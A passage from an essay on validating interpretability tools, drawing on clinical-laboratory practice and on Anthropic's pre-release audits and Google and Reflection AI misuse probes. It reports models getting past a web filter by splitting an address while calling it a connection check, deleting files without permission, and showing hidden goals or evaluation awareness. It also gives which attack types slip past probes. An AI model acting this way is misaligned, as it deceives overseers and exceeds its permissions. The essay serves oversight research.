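| Dictionary size | How many features a sparse autoencoder has | One feature may split into several narrower ones |
| Metric | How to score the effect of an intervention | Different parts of the network may appear most important |
| Pruning threshold | How weak an influence has to be before the analyst leaves it out of a graph | A weak but necessary link may disappear |
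| Feature label | What to call a feature after reading the texts that activate it | A broader or narrower label changes which cases count as errors |

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that activation patching can rank components differently depending on whether the analyst scores them by probabilities or by logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Suppose a network chooses between two answers. On one prompt, patching component A raises the right answer's lead by 2 logits, which takes its probability from 98% to 99.7%. On another prompt, where the network was undecided, patching component B raises the lead by only 1 logit, but the probability rises from 50% to 73%. The analyst would therefore rank A above B by logits but below it by probability.

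A test that used one metric is weak evidence about a result that used the other, even though neither metric is wrong. The same applies to every row of the table. Under US laboratory rules, almost every use of an interpretability tool would count as a modified test, which the laboratory has to validate itself.

### What repeated tries do to the error rate

Suppose a statistical test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. An analyst who makes 20 independent tries has a

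1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

chance of at least one false finding.

With 32 layers, three token positions, two datasets, three dictionary sizes and two metrics, there are 1,152 combinations to try, far more than twenty. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so these tries would not be independent and the formula would overstate the chance of at least one false positive. But the expected number of false positives does not depend on independence. If there is nothing to find, it is 5% of 1,152, or about 58.

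An analyst who has counted the tries can correct for them. With 20 tries, requiring each result to pass at 0.25% instead of 5% keeps the overall chance of a false finding below 5%. But some tries never get counted. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes the "garden of forking paths" argument that a reported p-value can be invalid even if the analyst ran only one test. For example, an analyst might notice a promising pattern at layer 14 and test only that layer, but would have tested layer 20 if the pattern had appeared there. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) points to the related result that repeatedly consulting the same data and adjusting the analysis can overfit the data even when every step looks sound.

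Choosing the best setting also exaggerates real effects. Suppose a probe's true AUROC is 0.80 at each of 20 layers. With 100 positive and 100 negative test cases, each measured value is typically off by about 0.03. If those errors are independent, the best of the 20 layers will score about 0.86 on average. An analyst who reports that score overstates the probe's performance, which will average 0.80 on new cases.

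Medical researchers have measured this effect for the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that flags people who score at or above a cutoff. For *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, they drew samples from a large pooled database and chose the best cutoff for each sample. They then compared that cutoff's apparent sensitivity, the share of depressed people it caught in the sample, with the sensitivity of the best cutoff in the full database. The apparent sensitivity was too high by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people, 2.2 points in samples of 500, and still 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. The researchers varied only the cutoff, whereas an interpretability analyst may vary seven settings.

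### Explanations of an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. They used the standard analysis of the time, which tested a great many places without correcting for their number. In some places in the salmon's brain, the signal appeared to predict the emotional situations.

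Méloux and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran a similar test on BERT, a language model from Google. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several of the main axes along which its activations varied were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

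Multiple testing could explain some of the correlations, but the probe probably succeeds because a random network still turns different words into different activations. A classifier can then learn which activations tend to come with bad reviews, using information that the network passes on from the text.

The remedy that Méloux and colleagues propose is to run the same method on B copies of the network with random weights and calculate

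p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

They tried this with 20 random copies for each of three probing tasks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. For the locations of named places, tested in a small open model called Pythia-160M, the final layers did.

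With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a layer can pass at the 5% level only by beating every copy. Correcting for the choice among BERT's 12 layers would require a p-value of about 0.4%, which takes at least 239 copies, so the test as run doesn't make this correction. It also can't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, especially since the later layers' advantage over the random copies was growing.

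A random network is like the drug-free plasma that laboratories use as a blank. A good blank resembles a real sample in everything except the analyte, but a random network lacks everything that training produces. A trained model that doesn't deceive would be a better blank for testing a deception probe. Méloux and colleagues call eliminating such artefacts a very low bar. Some uses don't require even that, since a probe that only sorts film reviews can work well whether or not training created the signal.

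### Six false findings in one research programme

The six failures that Reblitz-Richardson documents show how particular settings can cause trouble. For the attention heads, the faulty setting was a formula that ignored how the model normalises its activations, and for the known moral directions it was the token position.

Just before OLMo's answer, those directions scored 0.40 to 0.47. Random directions could reach 0.557, so a low score could not show that moral content was absent. Rescaling the activations lowered that limit only to 0.52.

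Reblitz-Richardson then ran the same check on GPT-OSS-20B, at the corresponding token. The measurement passed, because the known moral directions scored 0.53, above the limit of 0.48 for random directions. An analyst who had validated the measurement on GPT-OSS and then used the same settings on OLMo would not have known that it didn't work there.

Another failure came from the random directions used for comparison. In Qwen2.5-7B, one position in the activations accounts for 59% of their variance. Random directions drawn to match that variance nearly all point the same way, and the 95th percentile of their scores in the moral subspace was 0.92, so hardly any real direction could stand out. An analyst could reasonably fix this by rescaling every position to the same variance or by removing the few positions that dominate. Rescaling gave refusal a score of 0.20, above the 0.10 of the control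 directions. Removal gave it 0.21, below controls of 0.45 to 0.55. The two fixes support opposite conclusions about whether refusal overlaps with moral content, and an analyst who tried only one would have missed the disagreement. Llama-3.1 has a similar dominant position, but it did not affect measurements at the token just before the answer, where Reblitz-Richardson had feared it would.

The choice of layer produced an apparent difference between two models. Reblitz-Richardson compared how strongly adding harmful content pushed each model towards refusing with how strongly removing it pushed the model back. At layer 16, the asymmetry was +0.82 for Llama and −0.20 for OLMo, which made Llama look harder to push out of refusing than into it. But Llama's decision was already settled before layer 16. At layer 12, the values were −0.28 for Llama and −0.54 for OLMo, a gap of 0.26 instead of about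 1.0.

The remaining failure concerned GPT-OSS, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Editing that reasoning could make the model either refuse or comply, but the first test showed only the effect on refusal. Inserting incriminating text made the model refuse all seven harmless requests, while inserting exculpatory text did not make it comply with any of seven harmful ones. The model had been refusing the harmful requests so firmly that weak exculpatory text had no visible effect. With stronger exculpatory text, it complied with six out of ten harmful requests.

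These are the failures that someone noticed. Reblitz-Richardson has no estimate of how many others produced a plausible number that nobody re-examined.

### Two explanations of one mechanism

If a team reaches a wrong conclusion because of the settings it chose, a second team might catch the mistake. But in one well-studied case, the second team reached a different conclusion from the first, and only a third study reconciled them.

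All three studies trained small networks on problems like combining two shuffles. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and the network has to predict which single shuffle has the same effect as two done in sequence. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix and combines the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that it sorts shuffles into classes, such as all those that move the first card to third place, and uses the classes to find the answer. Both papers passed peer review. Lan and colleagues describe both as partly correct, but say they can't be compared directly because their methods differed.

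Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the same task and architecture and found a structure that the earlier studies had overlooked. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves, as a shuffle rearranges cards. The network therefore does use matrices, but they also follow the shuffling structure that the second explanation relies on.

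Wu and colleagues scored the explanations with a method from earlier work by Gross and colleagues that does not reward lucky choices. They turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy, which must never exceed the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. A good explanation should give a high minimum with less computation than running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

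An analyst could try a thousand explanations in this way without producing a false guarantee. But the new explanation did not give as strong a guarantee for the other 55% of the networks, and the team that proposed it also wrote the programs for the rival explanations. The method also requires a network small enough to analyse completely, which rules out chatbots for now.

### Developers who audit their own models

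Developers do much of the auditing of their own models, and some now delegate part of the work to earlier models. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.8, its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised training transcripts so that staff could look for worrying behaviour. Opus 4.7 also scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles. The two investigators in about 2,600 automated audit sessions were both Anthropic models, and one was a version of Opus 4.7.

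Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases. It checked whether the model gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's and concluded that this did not greatly affect the scores. That check would not reveal mistakes that both models make because they had similar training.

Shared mistakes make agreement less informative. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of serious problems. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the problems. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss

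0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%

so a problem is more than five times as likely to get past both.

The UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.8. Their tests added some independence but covered fewer scenarios than Anthropic's own audits.

A team can catch its own old mistakes if it reviews the work afresh. Reblitz-Richardson published a finding that a measure of fragility differed by a factor of 7 to 15 between a model's early and late layers. Most of the difference came from the scale of the activations, and correcting for scale reduced it to a factor of about two. The error went unnoticed through many re-readings in the working sessions that produced the number. A later re-reading within the same programme, which started without the context of those sessions, found the error, but only after publication.

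Independent analysts don't always agree, though. *ForkSCOPE* cites a 2022 project by Breznau and colleagues in which many teams worked separately on the same question. The differences the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in the teams' results, and 95.2% remained unexplained. An outside team free to choose its own settings may therefore just add another answer.

### Tests that a single laboratory develops and runs

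Clinical chemistry has the same difficulty with *laboratory-developed tests*, which a single laboratory both makes and uses. *FDA oversight of NSIGHT genomic research* explains that the laboratory's validation applies only to its own conditions, staff, equipment and patients. Inspectors review the validation during a survey every two years, so patients may receive results before the review.

Tests for PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide which cancer patients should receive immunotherapy, show why a validation may not apply once a laboratory adapts the test. *“Interchangeability” of PD-L1 immunohistochemistry assays* compares approved kits with laboratories' own versions. Results for a kit should apply to any laboratory that follows the instructions. But laboratories' own procedures often differed even with the same antibody and instrument, for instance in how much they diluted the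 antibody or how long they left it on the tissue. Two interpretability teams that both use "a linear probe on Llama" can differ in just as many ways.

The COVID-19 pandemic gave some idea of how often self-validation falls short. The FDA let laboratories use their own tests once they had validated them, and reviewed the evidence later. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021), nearly two-thirds of a sample of these laboratories' applications had design or validation problems that needed fixing before authorisation. This doesn't mean two-thirds of the tests gave wrong results, and the laboratories were working in an emergency. But they had not found or fixed the problems before the outside review, after which many corrected them with the FDA's help.

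The United States has not settled who should do such reviews. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have regulated most laboratory-developed tests as medical devices. A federal court struck it down in March 2025, and the agency removed it that September. In *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), the FDA estimated that losing the rule would forgo about $3.7 billion a year in benefits and save $1.4 billion in costs, though the ranges for the two estimates overlap.

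Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) describes the remaining oversight as fragmented. New York State, for example, reviews some of these tests before laboratories use them. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2026 would keep the tests outside the FDA's rules for devices. According to Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act* (2026), the bill would still require laboratories to meet a legal standard of validity, submit information about their tests to a central database and report errors.

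### Exploration first, then a locked trial

Adaptation also has credible defenders. Lan and colleagues think free-form exploration was right for a new field, but that interpretability now has enough experience to start setting standards. ADLM, an American association for laboratory medicine, points out that laboratories often develop their own tests because no suitable commercial test exists, for example to diagnose rare diseases.

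The six failures support this defence. The formula for attention heads worked on Llama and Qwen but was wrong by a factor of three on OLMo. Layer 16 was a reasonable place to measure OLMo but too late for Llama. If Reblitz-Richardson had kept every setting from the first model, the procedure would have given wrong results on the next.

People who both adapt and evaluate a tool could explore freely at first, then fix the settings before validating it. Medicine has a precedent in tests that use a formula to combine many molecular measurements into one result. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) warns that developers of such tests face a higher risk of overfitting, and that the biological reason for combining those measurements is often unclear. The report followed a scandal at Duke University, where researchers had used such tests to choose treatments in cancer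 trials, and outside statisticians could not reproduce the results behind the tests. Developers are now supposed to fix every computational step at the end of the discovery phase and, ideally, confirm the test on independent samples before validation begins.

An equivalent trial for an interpretability tool could run as follows:

1. The analysts try whatever they like on development models and data.
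2. They write down the claim, the acceptable error and every setting, and register the plan publicly.
3. Someone else prepares new cases, some with the property and some without, and conceals which are which.
4. The analysts run the procedure once and submit their answers before anyone reveals the labels.

The plan can lock a rule instead of a number. Layer 16 may be the wrong layer to read in the next model, but a rule to read the layer with the highest AUROC on specified training texts selects a layer for each model without anyone looking at the trial cases. Shire and Kim's repair for thresholds also uses a rule, setting the threshold so that 1% of stored harmless prompts exceed it. Such rules let a probe adapt to a new model while the procedure stays locked, which removes much of the objection to premise 6 for probes.

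Registering plans in advance is not enough, because a registered check can itself be wrong. Reblitz-Richardson registered plans and published dated amendments, but the original check on the attention-head formula accepted any ratio above 0.90. The correct ratio was 1, and the formula passed with 3.05. Locking that check would have preserved the mistake. Blind cases, whose answers are hidden from the people adapting the tool, offer better protection because a faulty tool will tend to get them wrong even if it passes its internal checks.

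New cases can also weaken a finding that looked secure. Reblitz-Richardson had concluded from 23 pairs of prompts that refusal responds to only a narrow, harm-related part of the moral content. Another 19 pairs, analysed alone, were inconclusive, although the effect pointed in the same direction. Pooling all 42 gave a clearer result. A strict trial would have reported the 19 new pairs alone and recorded the claim as unconfirmed, perhaps only because 19 was too few.

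A set of cases can serve as a blind test only once. If a team fails, studies its mistakes and adjusts the tool, those cases become development data and the next attempt needs new ones. The registry also has to record failures, because a useless tool with a 5% chance of passing any one trial has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 trials, even if every trial uses new cases.

Feature labels and attribution graphs are harder to lock before an evaluation because they depend on human judgment. For labels, the team can fix the instructions in advance and have two people label the features separately, without knowing what result the team hopes for. But when investigators build a graph to explain a single past incident, they choose what to include as they learn about the case. Their explanation can still serve as a hypothesis, which they can test by predicting how the model will respond to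 new prompts or interventions before they run them.

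## Can error rates be learned from so few uses?

Blind cases stop a team from fooling itself, but a trial with only a handful of them can't show that a tool's error rate is low. That is a problem for premise 7, which assumes that people use a tool often enough, on cases whose true answers become known, to learn how often it errs.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a tool's error rate is p and a team uses it on n independent cases. The chance that it makes no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

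p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A higher error rate than this would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

| Uses without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a tool has made no errors in n uses, 3/n is a good approximation of the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate once n exceeds about 30. A team that has seen one error needs 93 uses to put the bound at 5%, compared with 59 for a team that has seen none.

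Clinical laboratories sometimes have few cases too. If a yes-or-no test gets all 50 of the recommended positive specimens right, the upper bound on its miss rate is still about 6%. Miss rates are even harder to establish for rare diseases. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that laboratories look for in newborns, affects very roughly one baby in 12,000, so a laboratory that screens 50,000 babies a year sees about four cases. It soon knows its false-alarm rate precisely, but it would need some 15 years of perfect results to show that it misses fewer than 5% of affected babies. Screening programmes therefore pool confirmed cases from many laboratories, which works because the disorder raises the same substance in every affected baby's blood.

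The formula also assumes that the cases are alike and that somebody learns the true answer each time, so a reading can't be counted as correct just because nobody has contradicted it.

Sending many prompts to one model is no substitute for testing many models. Anthropic's 2,600 or so audit sessions with Opus 4.8 are plenty for estimating how often that model misbehaves in such sessions. But if something peculiar to Opus 4.8 misleads a tool, it could mislead the tool in all of them. Suppose a team tests a tool on 7 models with 1,000 prompts each, and the errors on any one model have a correlation of ρ. The results are then worth only

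7,000 / (1 + 999ρ)

independent cases. That is 69 if ρ is 0.1 and 14 if ρ is 0.5. More prompts would hardly help, because the number can never exceed 7/ρ.

Even for a single model, a clean record doesn't rule out rare misbehaviour. If 4,000 samples show none, the rate could still be 0.075%, or 750 cases in a million uses. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could exploit this by deliberately acting very rarely. The researchers told it to take a harmless action, such as using a certain variable name, in 1% of samples. It took the action in none of 4,000 samples without help, and in 18 when they suggested a way to make random choices.

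### Eight release audits

Anthropic has used interpretability tools in a series of pre-release audits. The last column of the table lists the evidence, apart from the tool's reading, on whether the answer was right.

| Model | Tools | Question | Evidence on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Changes in features during training; suppressing a direction | Does it behave well because it recognises tests? | Behaviour worsened under suppression |
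| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Suppressing directions | The same | Behavioural tests under suppression |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Features, attribution graphs, descriptions of activations, suppression | Why does it misreport a tool's output, switch languages or contradict its own arithmetic? Does it recognise tests? | A known labelling mistake for the arithmetic; mostly other tools for the rest |
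| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Features, probes, descriptions of activations, steering | Does it register that destructive acts and cover-ups break rules? Does it recognise tests? | Steering experiments; real coding sessions as a control |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Three directions, descriptions of activations | Does it recognise tests or reason about graders? | Suppression, with irrelevant directions as a control |
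| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Probes, descriptions of activations, steering | The same, and does it leave out what it knows about its own misbehaviour? | Transcripts for what it did; other tools and steering for why |
| Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | Probes | Do audits look like tests to it? | Auditors knew which sessions were audits, but probes and the model's own ratings disagreed |
| Mythos 5.2 (late 2026) | Several tools, feeding a score from 1 to 10 | Does awareness of a test shape its choices? | Little evidence of the effect on behaviour, according to cheema |

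The arithmetic problem comes closest to a case with a known answer. During training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48. Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace the 48 to a feature that promoted this answer and was already active while the model read the problem. A network trained to describe activations in words also gave 48 as the standard answer. Both results fit the facts, since the training label was wrong and the model had earned more reward for answering 48. But this was not a blind test, because Anthropic presents the results as support for an explanation it could reach from the training data.

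In five other transcripts, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in a different language. The descriptions of its activations mentioned that language long before the model switched. Anthropic had chosen transcripts in which the model switched, so we can't count these as five correct predictions and put the upper bound on the error rate at 45%. The transcripts can't show how often the descriptions mention another language, such as Russian, when the model goes on to answer in English.

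Auditors can more easily check a reading of what a model did than a reading of why it did it. In one audit, Mythos 5 had been told not to use the internet. After a filter blocked a web address, the model split the address into fragments and tried again, presenting this in its visible reasoning as a check on the connection. According to the descriptions of its activations, the step was a trick to get past the filter, which anyone can confirm by reading the command. In another transcript, the model gave up an exhaustive search after one attempt. The descriptions suggested that it was worried about running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left. A transcript can't confirm a motive like that, and Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be hallucinations.

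It can also be unclear what counts as an error. A probe for boredom flagged a session in which Mythos 5 had found the finished solution in a project's history and used it. Someone looking for misbehaviour would count the flag as a success, but someone validating a boredom probe might count it as a false alarm, so the two could calculate different error rates from the same result.

Even a single audit can provide estimates of some error rates. Anthropic applied its test for unspoken evaluation awareness to 465 real coding sessions with Mythos Preview, containing about 2,700 turns by the model. Seven turns, or about 0.3%, tested positive. If the model had no reason to suspect it was being tested in those sessions, all seven were false alarms. Anthropic cautions that the rate may be higher in real sessions with more at stake. Anthropic can't estimate how often the test misses evaluation awareness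 in the same way without an independent check on whether the model recognised it was being tested.

Even if someone could confirm that all eight audits had reached the right conclusion, the upper bound on the error rate would be 31%. That bound applies only if the audits were eight uses of one procedure, but the tools and questions kept changing. Premise 7 therefore fails for release audits, at least if the audits are the only source of cases.

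### Probes that screen every prompt

A probe that monitors live traffic is used many times. Google developed the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and this work guided the probes it has since deployed in Gemini.

For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data, which they also used to set the threshold. Because attacks are rare, they gave a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of a missed attack.

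The table compares three probe designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the prompt as text. The first probe averages its score over all tokens. The attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations. The rolling probe, which the researchers selected for further work, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

| Test set | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Rolling probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
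|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
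| Attacks disguised as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The attention probe was nearly as good as the rolling probe on short attacks, but it missed almost nine out of ten very long ones. Nobody could have predicted this from its results on short prompts. A chemist would say that prompts approaching a million tokens were outside the method's validated range.

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens outweigh the attack. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens that score +4 each, and every harmless token scores −1. In a 60-token prompt, the average is (200 − 10) / 60 ≈ 3.2, well above zero. If 900,000 tokens of harmless code follow the same attack, the average is almost exactly −1.

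Taking the highest window solves this, since a window inside the attack still averages +4. But a long prompt also has more windows that could cause a false alarm. If each of 900,000 windows independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, about 59% of long harmless prompts would trigger the probe. One design that relied on the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts also fixed it, cutting its misses to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute.

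### Where the labels come from

These are error rates on test sets, and they depend on how the researchers obtained the labels. Security experts selected and labelled the short attacks and the harmless security questions. For the long attacks, the researchers inserted known attacks into large collections of code. They generated the malicious conversations artificially, and for the disguised attacks they used a model to check that the response was harmful. They treated ordinary traffic as harmless. The researchers suspect that labelling mistakes account for some of the apparent errors.

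Live traffic is unlabeled, and having more of it helps much less in estimating the rate of misses than the rate of false alarms. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and the rolling probe performs as it did on short prompts. In a million prompts, it would catch 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Reviewers could count the false alarms almost exactly by reading every flagged prompt.

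The nine missed attacks are somewhere among 993,000 unflagged prompts. If reviewers read 10,000 of these at random, they will most likely find no attacks. The upper bound on the share of attacks among unflagged prompts would then be 0.03%, or nearly 300 missed attacks. So after reading 17,000 prompts in total, the reviewers could not rule out that the probe misses three-quarters of all attacks.

Checking unflagged prompts that scored just below the threshold would find near misses, but not an attack so diluted that it scores like ordinary code. A better method is to insert known attacks into the traffic and count how many the probe catches, much as laboratories run control samples alongside patients' samples. This gives a miss rate for the known attacks, but real attackers may use different ones.

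Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, had far more labels. They trained a probe for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, on over a million labelled chunks of sessions in which the model acts as an agent and uses tools. Each chunk contains one request, action or explanation. The probe scores every token as the session unfolds.

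In the test sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of sessions that contained none. With 25,004 harmful chunks in the test, sampling error is very small. The labels add more uncertainty. A language model produced them by working through a fixed set of questions about each chunk, following both branches when an answer was uncertain. A chunk received a label only if every branch led to the same verdict, and the results exclude unlabeled chunks.

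The 93.1% therefore measures how often the probe agreed with another model, the judge, on the clearer cases. If the judge had left out a tenth of the harmful chunks, and the probe caught only half of those, the overall figure would be 89%.

At the same setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, about a tenth of its rate on the harmless test sessions, which included more difficult material. So an error rate depends on the mix of cases as well as the tool. One text classifier that Alfano and colleagues tried flagged none of the ordinary sessions. They calculate an upper limit of 0.12% for its error rate, slightly above the 0.09% from the formula for a record with no errors, because they use a different kind of interval.

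Attackers also change their methods when a monitor blocks them, whereas a patient's blood does not change to evade a test. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated attacker had made on Beam without the probe. The share of attempts that succeeded unflagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test, at least one successful attack still went unflagged. An attacker who learned which attacks worked would use them more often, and the 0.56% average would no longer apply.

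Premise 7 therefore holds for live monitors' false alarms, but it holds for their misses only if researchers can supply attacks that resemble real ones.

### Planting a behaviour to find

Researchers can also create cases for release audits. They train a model to have a hidden property, without telling the auditors what it is, and see whether the auditors find it. These *planted-behaviour models*, often called model organisms, provide the known answer that an ordinary release audit lacks.

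In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the reward systems in its training would favour, including odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and had no access to its internals or training data.

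With three successes out of four, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The teams also differed in their tools and access, and all examined the same model.

AI agents can repeat an audit far more often. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers had an agent carry out the same kind of investigation, with tools for chatting with the model, analysing data and reading its internals. A single investigation uncovered the hidden objective 13% of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%. Repeating the audit makes these estimates more precise, but they apply only to this planted objective.

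*AuditBench* (2026) addresses that problem with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing the regulation of AI. The models don't disclose the behaviour when asked directly. An auditing agent did best with tools that only send prompts and collect the answers, although interpretability tools sometimes helped.

Several of the 56 models share each behaviour, so they are not independent cases, just as 56 tubes of blood from 14 patients would not be. If a tool found the behaviour in all 56 models, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 5% if the cases were independent, but 19% if the tool always succeeded or failed on all the models that share a behaviour. The right figure is somewhere between the two.

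A trial also needs models with nothing planted, or an auditor could get a perfect score by reporting a hidden goal every time. It is hard to confirm that these models have no hidden goals, because ordinary training may have given them some that nobody has noticed. Researchers can at least check whether auditors wrongly report one of the 14 planted behaviours in a model that never received it.

### Does a planted behaviour resemble a natural one?

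Even a thousand models with planted behaviours would be of little use if tools responded differently to those behaviours than to ones that arise in ordinary training. Clinical chemists have the same concern about artificial samples, which aren't always commutable, meaning that an assay may respond to them differently than to patient samples.

Home glucose meters, for example, come with a bottled control solution that contains a known amount of glucose but no red blood cells. Red cells affect how blood moves through a test strip, and different brands of strip correct for them differently. Two brands could both read 6.0 millimoles per litre on a patient's blood, but 5.6 and 6.6 on the control solution. An outside scheme that used the solution to compare them would report a disagreement that affects no patient. It could also miss a real disagreement, because two brands might agree on the solution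 but differ on the blood of a patient with few red cells. Manufacturers therefore give each type of strip its own acceptable range for the solution, and staff use the solution mainly to check that a meter is working.

To test whether a material is commutable, a laboratory measures a set of patients' samples with two methods and plots one result against the other. It then measures the material with both methods and adds that point to the plot. If the new point falls within the scatter of the patients' points, the material is commutable for that pair of methods. The laboratory doesn't need to know the true value of any sample.

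Interpretability researchers could copy this procedure by applying two tools to transcripts from models that cheated without being trained to, and then to transcripts from models with planted cheating. If the relationship between the two tools' results differs between the groups, the models with planted cheating are a poor stand-in for models that cheat without being trained to.

The test is informative, though, only if the tools agree fairly closely on the natural cases. In the Mythos Preview audit, Anthropic found that its probe for evaluation awareness correlated only weakly with judgments based on descriptions of activations. Almost any planted case would fall within that much scatter.

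There is direct evidence that some planted behaviours are unusually easy to detect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues recorded models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text, before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and subtracted one set from the other. The difference revealed what the fine-tuning had been about. When they added it to the model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data, even though the prompt had nothing to do with that subject.

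A tool could succeed on such a model by detecting that it had recently been trained on one subject, without detecting anything specific to a hidden goal. This is like a meter that responds to the thickener in the control solution. Minder and colleagues largely removed the trace of this training by mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, so better methods of planting goals can reduce the problem.

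*AuditBench* provides further evidence that the planting method matters. Auditors succeeded more often with models trained on artificial documents about a behaviour than with models trained on demonstrations of it. Since neither group's success rate carries over to the other, we can't assume that either carries over to natural behaviours. Similarly, Alfano and colleagues found that, at the same thresholds, their probe did worse on data from real deployment than on attacks they had generated.

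Natural behaviours can also have a different history from planted ones. Anthropic studied destructive actions by early versions of Mythos Preview, such as deleting files without permission, and found that many of these behaviours were present before the model's later training. A tool that compares a model before and after fine-tuning would detect little in such cases. But other unwanted behaviours in the same model were more like planted ones, since Anthropic could trace them to training data that had rewarded very similar actions. Sometimes a simple text search for a telltale phrase or command was enough to find that data.

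Cases like these could help connect planted behaviours with natural ones. Anthropic established their cause from the training data, as it did for the wrong label behind Opus 4.6's arithmetic, so the answer doesn't depend on an interpretability tool. Developers could keep the affected versions of their models and give them to auditors who don't know the cause. A developer that saved five such cases from each release would need 12 releases to collect the 59 required for a 5% bound, and several developers could reach that number sooner by pooling their cases. The collection would still overrepresent faults that are easy to notice, so a tool would probably do better on it than on hidden faults.

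## Which parts of fit-for-purpose validation still apply?

Pooling confirmed faults would take years, and a developer that has to decide on a release this month can't wait that long. Many of the other validation requirements don't depend on a large collection of cases. For each of the main ones, the table lists what a laboratory needs to meet it and what interpretability researchers can use instead.

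| Requirement | What a laboratory needs | What interpretability has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Someone who knows the decision | The same | Applies unchanged |
| Limits set beforehand | The cost of a wrong result, or data on biological variation | The cost of a wrong result | Applies unchanged when limits come from consequences |
| Positive and negative controls | Samples with known answers | Labelled prompts; random directions | Applies unchanged |
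| Selectivity | Samples containing likely interfering substances | Harmless prompts that look harmful; checks for side effects | Applies, but analysts have to guess what might interfere |
| Locked procedure | Written instructions | A recorded value or rule for every setting | Applies unchanged |
| Precision | Repeated measurements of one sample | Repeats with new seeds, data and analysts | Needs changing, because identical runs agree automatically |
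| Revalidation after a change | A list of events that trigger it | Stored prompts and a record of every update | Needs changing, because each fine-tuned version needs a re-test |
| Blind trials on shared cases | One sample divided among many laboratories | Copies of one model with a known fault | Needs changing, because a case is spent once its answer is known |
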